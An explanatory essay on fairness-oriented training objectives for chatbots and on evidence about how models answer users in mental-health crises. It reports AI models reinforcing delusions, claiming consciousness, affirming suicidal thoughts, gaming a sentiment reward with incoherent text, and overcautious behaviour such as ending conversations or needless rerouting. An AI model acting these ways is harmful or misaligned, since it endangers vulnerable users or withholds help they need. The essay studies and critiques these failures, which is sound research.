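Per-segment tests can show a developer which users a chatbot serves badly. One response is to change the training objective. Researchers have tried replacing the average reward with objectives that depend on the worst-served group, the worst outcomes, or whether each answer is safe.

### Raising the lowest group mean

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the policy with the highest value of

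min(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ),

where m is again the mean reward in each segment and min picks out the lowest. A segment's share of traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so a group of any size can decide the outcome.

Suppose people in crisis account for 1% of conversations and a developer has three candidate models.

| Model | Mean reward, ordinary conversations | Mean reward, people in crisis | Average reward | Lowest segment mean |
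|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.894 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.810 | 0.81 |

Model A has the highest average score but answers people in crisis badly. The worst-group objective ranks B above A, and B scores only 0.02 lower for everyone else. But it also ranks C above B, even though C scores just 0.01 higher than B for people in crisis and 0.07 lower for everyone else.

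A mixture of the two objectives avoids both extremes:

(1 − t) × average reward + t × lowest segment mean.

In this example B wins for any t between about 3% and 87%, so the developer doesn't have to choose t precisely. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) also suggest this kind of trade-off in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They warn that the pure worst-group objective may be too conservative, but leave the choice of trade-off to later research.

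One method trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It gives each group a weight and, at each update, multiplies that weight by e^(step size × loss). The loss is higher when the policy fits the group's choices worse. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.9. With a step size of 1, the second group's share of the total weight rises to 67% after one update and 80% after two. Once the losses are equal, the shares stop changing. The method also corrects for the number of comparisons from each group, so that a small group isn't at a disadvantage.

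### Experiments with opinions and tastes

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks on two image tasks and one language task. The method raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points while average accuracy stayed high, but only when the researchers limited how closely the network fitted its training data, for instance by stopping training early. Without such a limit it failed, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly. That leaves no group with a high training loss to reduce, even though the network may still do badly on new examples from some groups. A chatbot could memorise a few dozen crisis conversations in the same way.

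Ramesh and colleagues tested their version by training Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to match the most common survey answers in each of five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan). Compared with ordinary preference training, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served countries had also started out behind. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. The method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

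The best-known variant for reward models is MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first measured how badly a single reward model serves a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
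| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

An accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually gave a higher score to the answer the minority rejected. MaxMin-RLHF therefore learns a separate reward model for each group and, at each step, trains the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. Judged by the minority's standards, the MaxMin chatbot won 60.0% of comparisons, while a chatbot trained with a single reward model on a 10-to-1 split between the groups won 45.1%. By the majority's standards, the win rates were 57.5% and 55.1%. But the MaxMin reward models were trained on an even split, so this comparison favors MaxMin. When the single reward model was also trained on an even split, the second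 group gained only 2 to 8 points from MaxMin across three pairs of groups. With 50 prompts, chance could account for differences of that size.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the smaller of the MaxMin experiments and found that the method does poorly when the worst-off group is also rare. The minority did not come close to parity until it made up about 20% of the population. Their alternative learns traits common to both groups from everyone's comparisons, and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how it differs. They tested both methods on three tasks, which were completing film reviews, solving school mathematics problems and replying to single messages. For the reviews, the majority wanted brief text and the minority wanted text that was both brief and positive. For mathematics, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority detailed ones.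 The table gives the minority's mean score on these two tasks.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the groups' exact preferences, which no developer would have, scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, though it did worse than MaxMin in mathematics at 15% and 20%. The researchers had built a common preference into both tasks, for brevity in the reviews and correctness in mathematics. Someone in a manic episode also shares many preferences with other users, but the shared part of the reward model can't capture the differences that matter. Even the 1% minority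 is 20 times the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking.

These methods also make training harder. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model can keep the policy close to the majority's preferences, because the base model has already learned them. To address this, the paper uses separate base models for the majority and the minority.

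### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer can avoid defining groups by training on the lowest-scoring answers, whoever receives them. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR = mean of R, counting only outcomes where R ≤ q.

R is the reward for an outcome, and q is the cut-off that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. If nine answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, their average is 0.82, but the CVaR at α = 20% is 0.5, the mean of the lowest two scores.

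Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models. The models had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without insults. Training began with all the answers, so the models could learn what a good one looked like, and then focused increasingly on the worst. In the published GPT-2 results, this version beat ordinary reward training, especially on the most negative prompts, and showed no sign of doing worse on the others.

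One of their examples shows how much the output depends on the choice of reward. The prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off as it turned to the acting. The ordinarily trained model's continuation scored −1.50 for sentiment. The risk-averse model scored +0.69 with a continuation in which the reviewer called the acting fantastic and said they would watch the film again and again. This raised the reward, but the review no longer made sense. A chatbot rewarded for positive language in this way might respond cheerfully to a user in despair.

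CVaR also doesn't guarantee that rare users get much weight. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are about 0.01% of ChatGPT traffic by OpenAI's estimate, so even if all of them got terrible answers, they would make up only 1% of the worst 1% of outcomes. The rest might be broken code and wrong sums. A smaller α would help only if the reward scored dangerous answers below useless ones.

It would also waste more computing, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. If a developer generates answers in the usual way and trains only on the worst 1%, 99 of every 100 answers go unused. The paper proposes sampling low-scoring answers more often, much as importance sampling does in testing.

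*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires a new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given harm score. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way were more robust to safety violations than models trained with a limit on average harm, and about as helpful. But if the developer pools all conversations, a model could still meet the requirement by becoming safer for most people and more dangerous for a few.

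### Safety on every prompt

Some developers train a second model to score harm. In Safe RLHF, an earlier method that many papers build on, this cost model gives each answer a cost C. An answer counts as safe if C is 0 or less, and training maximises helpfulness while requiring

average of C ≤ 0.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how a limit on average cost can allow unsafe answers. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation. An extremely cautious answer about fireworks could offset a dangerous answer to a suicidal user.

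Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), requires C ≤ 0 for every answer. It does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

λ × average of max(C, 0).

Safe answers now count as 0, so they can't cancel unsafe ones. In the example, this raises the average from −2.5 to 2.5. The penalty weight λ grows until no unsafe answers remain or it reaches its maximum.

Peng and colleagues trained two small models on a public set of mostly harmful prompts. The cost model and GPT-4 then judged the answers, partly on different prompts.

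| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met the average limit comfortably, but the same cost model classified nearly a quarter of its answers as unsafe. RePO did much better, and its helpfulness scores rose slightly while those of Safe RLHF fell. GPT-4's lower figures are probably more reliable, because RePO was trained against the cost model that produced the higher ones. The helpfulness scores come from the same kind of prompts used in training, so they don't show whether RePO made ordinary conversations worse.

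Rare unsafe answers can still get little weight in RePO. If one prompt in 2,000 gets an answer with a cost of 5 and all the others are safe, the average violation is only 0.0025. That could have little effect on training until λ became very large.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against enforcing safety on each answer separately, because training would then focus on the single worst violation and become brittle. It instead penalises max(average of C, 0), where C is the safety cost of an answer. Costs of −10 and 5 have a negative average, so they incur no penalty. This may be more stable, but it lets safe answers offset harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a statistical guarantee that a model meets its safety limit, but if that limit applied to average harm, safe answers could still offset harmful ones.

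### Finding the group

None of these researchers tested their models with users in crisis, real or simulated. They defined groups by country or by taste, and their difficult cases were harmful requests and hostile text. Applying the methods to high-stakes user states would raise problems that mostly did not arise in these experiments.

Ramesh and colleagues wrote each person's group into the prompt, and Mukherjee and colleagues assumed they knew every rater's group. A chatbot developer would instead have to rely on a detector to identify the group. In the earlier example of a detector for psychosis or mania, only about 1% of the flagged messages were real cases, so raising the flagged group's mean reward would mostly mean pleasing people who had neither condition.

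Chakraborty and colleagues showed that labels aren't always necessary. Their algorithm sorted simulated users into groups based on their choices, and everyone was in the correct group after four rounds. But it assigns each person to one group permanently, even though someone who is manic in March may be well in June. A developer could sort conversations instead of people, but a single conversation contains little feedback to sort by, and the user's state may change partway through.

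*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts during training by how difficult they currently are for the model. This suits reasoning tasks, where a wrong answer earns a low reward, but it wouldn't identify a user who happily accepts a harmful answer. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO also assumes the data within each group stays the same. It can shift weight between groups, but it doesn't account for changes in what people in crisis write about or how they write.

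Small groups also make the ratings noisier. Suppose a developer has only 25 ratings from each of 30 groups, and every group's true rate of good answers is 80%. By chance, the lowest group would typically appear to have about 64% good answers, and training would concentrate on it for no reason. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons that guarantees finding the worst-off group can grow with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how far that group differs from the next, so halving the gap could multiply the number by 16.

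Deliberately collecting comparisons from small groups would reduce the noise. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that choosing comparisons to maximise average benefit can leave a group's needs unmet even when the labelling budget could have covered everyone's. Giving such groups suitable extra weight when choosing what to label can fix this.

### When the group's own reward is wrong

Giving a group extra weight helps it only if the reward reflects the group's interests. Suppose the 1% in the first example are people with delusions, the reward is their approval, and Model A endorses their beliefs while Model B doesn't. Their mean reward might be 0.95 for A and 0.60 for B. The lowest segment mean is now 0.90 for A, from ordinary conversations, and 0.60 for B. The worst-group objective therefore selects A, even though A does these users more harm.

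CVaR would fail in the same way, because the endorsements would score well and the careful answers would fall into the lowest-scoring share. A separate cost model could still penalise the endorsements, but only if it classified them as harmful.

A reward model that starts out roughly right can also become misleading as training optimizes against it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the predicted reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers first improves and then declines. Worst-group training could hasten this decline for a small group, because it optimizes hardest where the reward model is based on few comparisons.

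One defence is to judge a policy by its lowest score across several plausible reward models. But the paper argues that the lowest score isn't always the right standard, and instead uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result. Regret could also help when comparing groups of users. People in crisis may rate every answer lower than other users do. A worst-group objective would then keep giving up quality for other users to make tiny gains for people in crisis, as it did in choosing Model C. Using regret would direct training towards groups for whom much better answers are available.

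Regret still depends on a reward that ranks answers correctly. For people in crisis, a developer could get one by having clinicians compare answers instead of relying on users' approval. But clinicians' time is expensive, so the reward model would again have to learn from a small sample of comparisons.

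## Whether targeted testing has been followed by fewer failures

In 2025 OpenAI brought in clinicians to help define a good answer to someone in crisis, which can't be determined from users' approval. It released the resulting update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October and published comparisons with earlier versions later that month.

### The October 2025 update

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. According to OpenAI, their work included writing ideal answers to test messages, rating different models' answers and advising on the general approach. The company also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. The guides cover psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy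 use from attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes one failure the company wanted to fix. If a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they feel invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest.

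The company measured the effect of the update in three ways.

| Area | Live traffic: estimated fall in answers short of the guides, compared with August's GPT-5 | Hard test cases: share of answers that met the guides, August → October | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 answers) |
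| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 answers) |

The live-traffic estimate is closest to what users experienced, but it is only a relative fall, which would be 65% whether the share of failing answers dropped from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The estimate also covers every answer that didn't fully meet the guides, so dangerous answers may have fallen by more or less than clumsy ones.

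False alarms add to the uncertainty. Suppose only one in ten conversations that OpenAI's detector flags involves a real emergency. The overall rate of poor answers could then fall from 20% to 7% while the rate in real emergencies stayed at 20%, if the rate in the other conversations fell to about 5.6%.

On the hard test cases, scored by judge models, failures in the first area fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the update, says that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

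Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared the October model with the older GPT-4o. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that improvement and the later 65% applied to the same conversations, the October model would have given about 74% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o. Clinicians found 39% fewer in conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. These results don't contradict one another, because the conversations and the scoring differed, but quoting only the largest figure would overstate what clinicians saw.

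The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. Two people who each approved of half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

### How test design can inflate the gain

A test made from an old model's failures favours any new model that fails on different prompts. Suppose two models each answer 10% of prompts badly, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test entirely from prompts that the first model always fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's test was less extreme, since the August model scored 27% on it, but this effect probably accounts for part of the 65-point gain.

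OpenAI also says that it uses its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. It makes sense to train a model towards a clear definition of a good answer, but a high score then shows mainly that the model has learned that definition. Other evidence is needed to show that such answers help people.

The system card gives scores for nine subjects outside mental health, including hate, harassment and illicit activity, which allow a rough comparison. Their failure rates typically fell by about a quarter between August and October, although the rate for extremism rose slightly. Failure rates fell by 44% and 47% on the two existing self-harm tests, and by 90% and 95% on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

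This is some of the best published evidence that the targeted work had an effect, because both versions were GPT-5 Instant and OpenAI released them only seven weeks apart. If general improvements to the model were the only cause, the failure rates would probably have fallen by more similar amounts. But the new tests may have contained more of the August model's own failures than the older ones did, which would produce the same pattern.

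### OpenAI's results in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. A harder test soon revealed more failures. In May 2026, OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which help the chatbot consider earlier warning signs that change the meaning of a later request. In long simulated conversations, performance on safe answers improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively.

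A 50% improvement is possible only if the chatbot previously gave the safe answer in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases. That is well below 95%, but the tests posed different problems. A model can respond well to an explicit request late in a long conversation and still fail to notice that a harmless-looking request is dangerous because of something the user wrote an hour earlier.

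Digital Trends, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of answers in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even with a 1% failure rate per reply, the chance of at least one failure grows as a conversation gets longer, though failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected than if failures were independent. Anthropic's score of 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 isn't directly comparable, because it came from single messages.

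OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. That makes about 344 emergencies, compared with about 18 conversations involving suicidal crises or psychosis in HealthBench.

More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries worked on the new test. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance, so a dangerous error can count for more than a missing courtesy. But if testers just add up the points, those gained for warmth and sound information elsewhere in an answer could partly offset those lost for a dangerous sentence.

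OpenAI found that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right background and judging how urgent a situation was. The company designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results, so Diario TI cautions against treating the scores as independent clinical validation. The test's mix of topics also doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT.

In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began reporting separate test results for answers to users under 18. The tests are based on some of its most challenging examples from real use and cover subjects including self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI again warns that the results should not be read as estimates of how often failures occur in typical use.

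### GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o

The most detailed independent comparison is *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London. The researchers tested how five models responded to a user who had come to believe the world was a computer simulation.

One of the researchers played a user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. Lee was depressed, withdrawn and increasingly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers then gave each tested model this conversation as if the model had written the chatbot's replies, followed by a new message from Lee. In some messages, he proposed stopping his psychiatric medication or withdrawing from his family. The models answered 12 of the new messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. They answered another four only with the full history.

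Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several measures, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages four of these: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI, such as saying it is conscious. The safety score averages questioning the delusion, showing concern, directing the user to outside help, and calming the conversation.

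| Model | Released | Mean risk score | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-5.2's risk score was 92% lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it, so a test without the long history would have made the model look much safer than it was. GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no history, but with the full history it took on the persona from the transcript and claimed to be an emergent mind. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer answers as the history grew. The safer models often took responsibility for the chatbot's earlier mistakes so that a change of course wouldn't seem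 like a betrayal.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast came out 18 months after GPT-4o, but their scores were not significantly better. In SIM-VAIL, newer models were safer on average, but Grok was an exception. Differences between developers therefore seem to matter, although neither study can show whether they come from testing, training data or something else.

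The transcript provides a little evidence about OpenAI's progress. In September 2025, before the October update, the researcher talked to a version of GPT-5 that adopted a name, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. This was only one role-played conversation, but it shows that the earlier GPT-5 could fail badly in a long exchange. GPT-5.2, released three months later, resisted the same material.

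Most of the study's scores are based on a single answer to each message at each length of history, and one rater alone scored 135 of the 195 answers. Nicholls and colleagues generated five more answers in each of two cases and found them largely consistent. In one of these cases, Grok affirmed the user's suicidal thoughts in four of the five. The researchers also used the programming interface, where a model may behave differently than in the ChatGPT app. They tested the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update of April 2025 and any later safety changes. The gap between that release and GPT-5.2 therefore reflects 19 months of changes at OpenAI, and the work with clinicians was only one of them.

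### Transluce's study and contrary results

Transluce used simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania to test many more models, 77 versions according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. If Transluce divided its 50,000 conversations evenly, each version had about 650, or roughly four with each of the 157 simulated users. That is enough to compare models on common failures, but a version with a failure rate of nearly 0.5% could still show no failures in 650 conversations.

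Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on a study of 14 kinds of behaviour, in which leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Among the older models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. According to Digital Trends, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at avoiding both feeding possible delusions and making users overly dependent on it, but the article gives no rates.

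OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic by scanning real chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns from them. Lack of realism is a common weakness of simulations, but this remedy makes the test depend partly on what the companies' own detectors flagged. The patterns would leave out users whose distress those detectors missed.

Most models were still too willing to help with a farewell note or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, the same answer contained both advice to seek support and the harmful material the user had asked for. Axios describes this as an improvement on older models, which more often gave the material with no safety advice. But a test that checked only for a crisis line would pass such an answer.

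OpenAI called the study's results encouraging progress and said it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they could improve, and cited its expert-informed training and its classifiers that detect signs of crisis. Google said Gemini continues to improve. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, expects there will always be failures and argues for anticipating them instead of hoping for a perfect model.

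Other tests support the view that models have improved most where the danger is obvious. Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. A companion test on eating disorders included users who presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness. A model that would respond carefully to an open admission of an eating disorder may encourage a user who praises their own discipline.

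The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a contrary result when it sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful answers and to continue risky conversations. If the group used the August version, the result does not apply to the October update, but it conflicts with OpenAI's earlier claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The results may partly differ because the group's prompts covered eating disorders and substance abuse, which were not among the three areas that OpenAI reported on.

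Two months after the update, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025) reported that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had found that the free version of ChatGPT still sometimes gave dangerous advice to people with mental illness. The finding doesn't show that the update failed, because a model can give far fewer dangerous answers and still give some to a tester who looks for them.

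### Whether the testing caused the improvement

OpenAI made several other changes at the same time as the tests. It trained GPT-5, a new model, with a new safety method called safe completions, which aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. Alongside the October work, it also widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It revised its Model Spec too. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in poor answers about self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards, so even that estimate doesn't isolate the model's effect.

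By February 2026 OpenAI had also introduced parental controls and was preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In a later announcement, OpenAI mentioned a model that predicts users' ages and raised its count of mental health experts to more than 260. Comparisons of ChatGPT in different years therefore mix the effects of better answers with the effects of different rules about who gets which answer. Tests through the API avoid some of this mixing, but the models they compare still differ in many ways.

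No published study seems to compare two releases that differ only in whether they were developed with per-segment testing. A developer could train two versions from the same base model, use results for each segment to improve only one of them, and have outsiders test both on conversations that neither team had seen. The developer would also need a third version, trained on general clinical examples without using segment results, to separate the effect of testing from the effect of extra training data.

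ChatGPT is also large enough for a trial with real users. Suppose an update cut bad answers to people in a crisis segment by 65%, from 5% to 1.75%. By the standard calculation used for the earlier A/B tests, a trial would need about 480 people from that segment in each arm, or about 320,000 users per arm if the segment made up 0.15% of users. Withholding a safety improvement for long would be hard to defend, but a company that releases an update in stages could compare people who have it with people still waiting.

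Testing also has to be detailed enough to show developers what to fix. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* found that models' mental health scores on HealthBench were within 0.047 of their overall scores. A developer who added only the mental health score might see no reason to change anything. The paper recommends reporting results by subgroup and type of failure, which would direct attention to specific failures, such as missed psychosis, rather than to mental health in general.

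### False alarms and rerouting

Extra caution affects many people who don't need it, because detectors make mistakes and crises are rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million weekly users are in a suicidal crisis, and a chatbot reroutes anyone its detector flags. On a sensitive setting, the detector catches 90% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The chatbot then reroutes 1,350 people in crisis and 9,985 others, so about seven in eight rerouted users are not in crisis.

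A stricter setting might catch 60% of people in crisis and flag 0.1% of everyone else. It would reroute 900 people in crisis and about 1,000 others. Compared with the sensitive setting, it would needlessly reroute almost 9,000 fewer people but miss 450 more people in crisis. The sensitive setting is better if reaching one more person in crisis is worth about 20 needless reroutings.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens after it flags someone. A brief question about how the person is feeling is a minor inconvenience to an ordinary user, but a refusal or a sudden change in the chatbot's manner halfway through a conversation about grief is more disruptive. Rerouting also overrides a user's choice of model, and subscribers had already complained when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

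A detector can also both raise false alarms and miss real crises. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study of OpenAI's health service in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in certain higher-risk ones. The service also underestimated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that physicians judged to be emergencies. Changing the alert threshold can't fix both errors, since lowering it would add alerts for people at low risk and raising it would miss more people at high risk, so the detector has to get better at telling the two groups apart.

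### Over-caution and adults' choices

A chatbot's caution can also harm people in crisis. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when someone expresses suicidal thoughts may leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned, and discourage them from seeking more help. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated user's descent into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering. Ending the conversation there avoids endorsing the delusion, but it leaves an isolated person without a reply when they are most ill.

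The October 2025 post and system card don't report how often the new model was needlessly cautious with ordinary users. They do show that, on a set of short factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The mental health work may not have caused this, since an update can contain many changes. MentalHealthBench should make over-caution easier to measure, because more than half of its conversations are not acute and its criteria include respect for the user's autonomy. OpenAI consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about the non-acute conversations.

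A chatbot that refused to write fiction about suicide would avoid many of the failures Transluce found, but it would also turn away novelists and people writing about a relative's death. Yet calling something fiction doesn't make it safe. Schwettmann said that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction Claude had been writing, in which it predicted how she herself might react. A chatbot that has read the earlier conversation could help the novelist and still ask a user like the friend whether the story is about them.

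Another, broader argument is that adults should be free to choose. People may lawfully read bleak books, take up dangerous sports and confide in whomever they like, and many use a chatbot because it doesn't treat them as patients. Dataconomy reports that Altman planned to relax some content restrictions for adults, including those on erotic conversations, while keeping safety protocols. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described time with real people as competition for ChatGPT, and notes that users' attachment to a product can increase engagement.

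The argument is strongest for people who understand the risk and would make the same choice next week, and weaker for someone in a manic episode, who may later regret decisions that felt like their own. Letting users name a trusted contact is one way to respect both groups, since an adult can decide while well whom the chatbot should involve if they become ill. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was considering an opt-in feature that would let ChatGPT contact that person in severe cases. But this would protect only users who set it up in advance, and someone with no history of mental illness may see no reason to.
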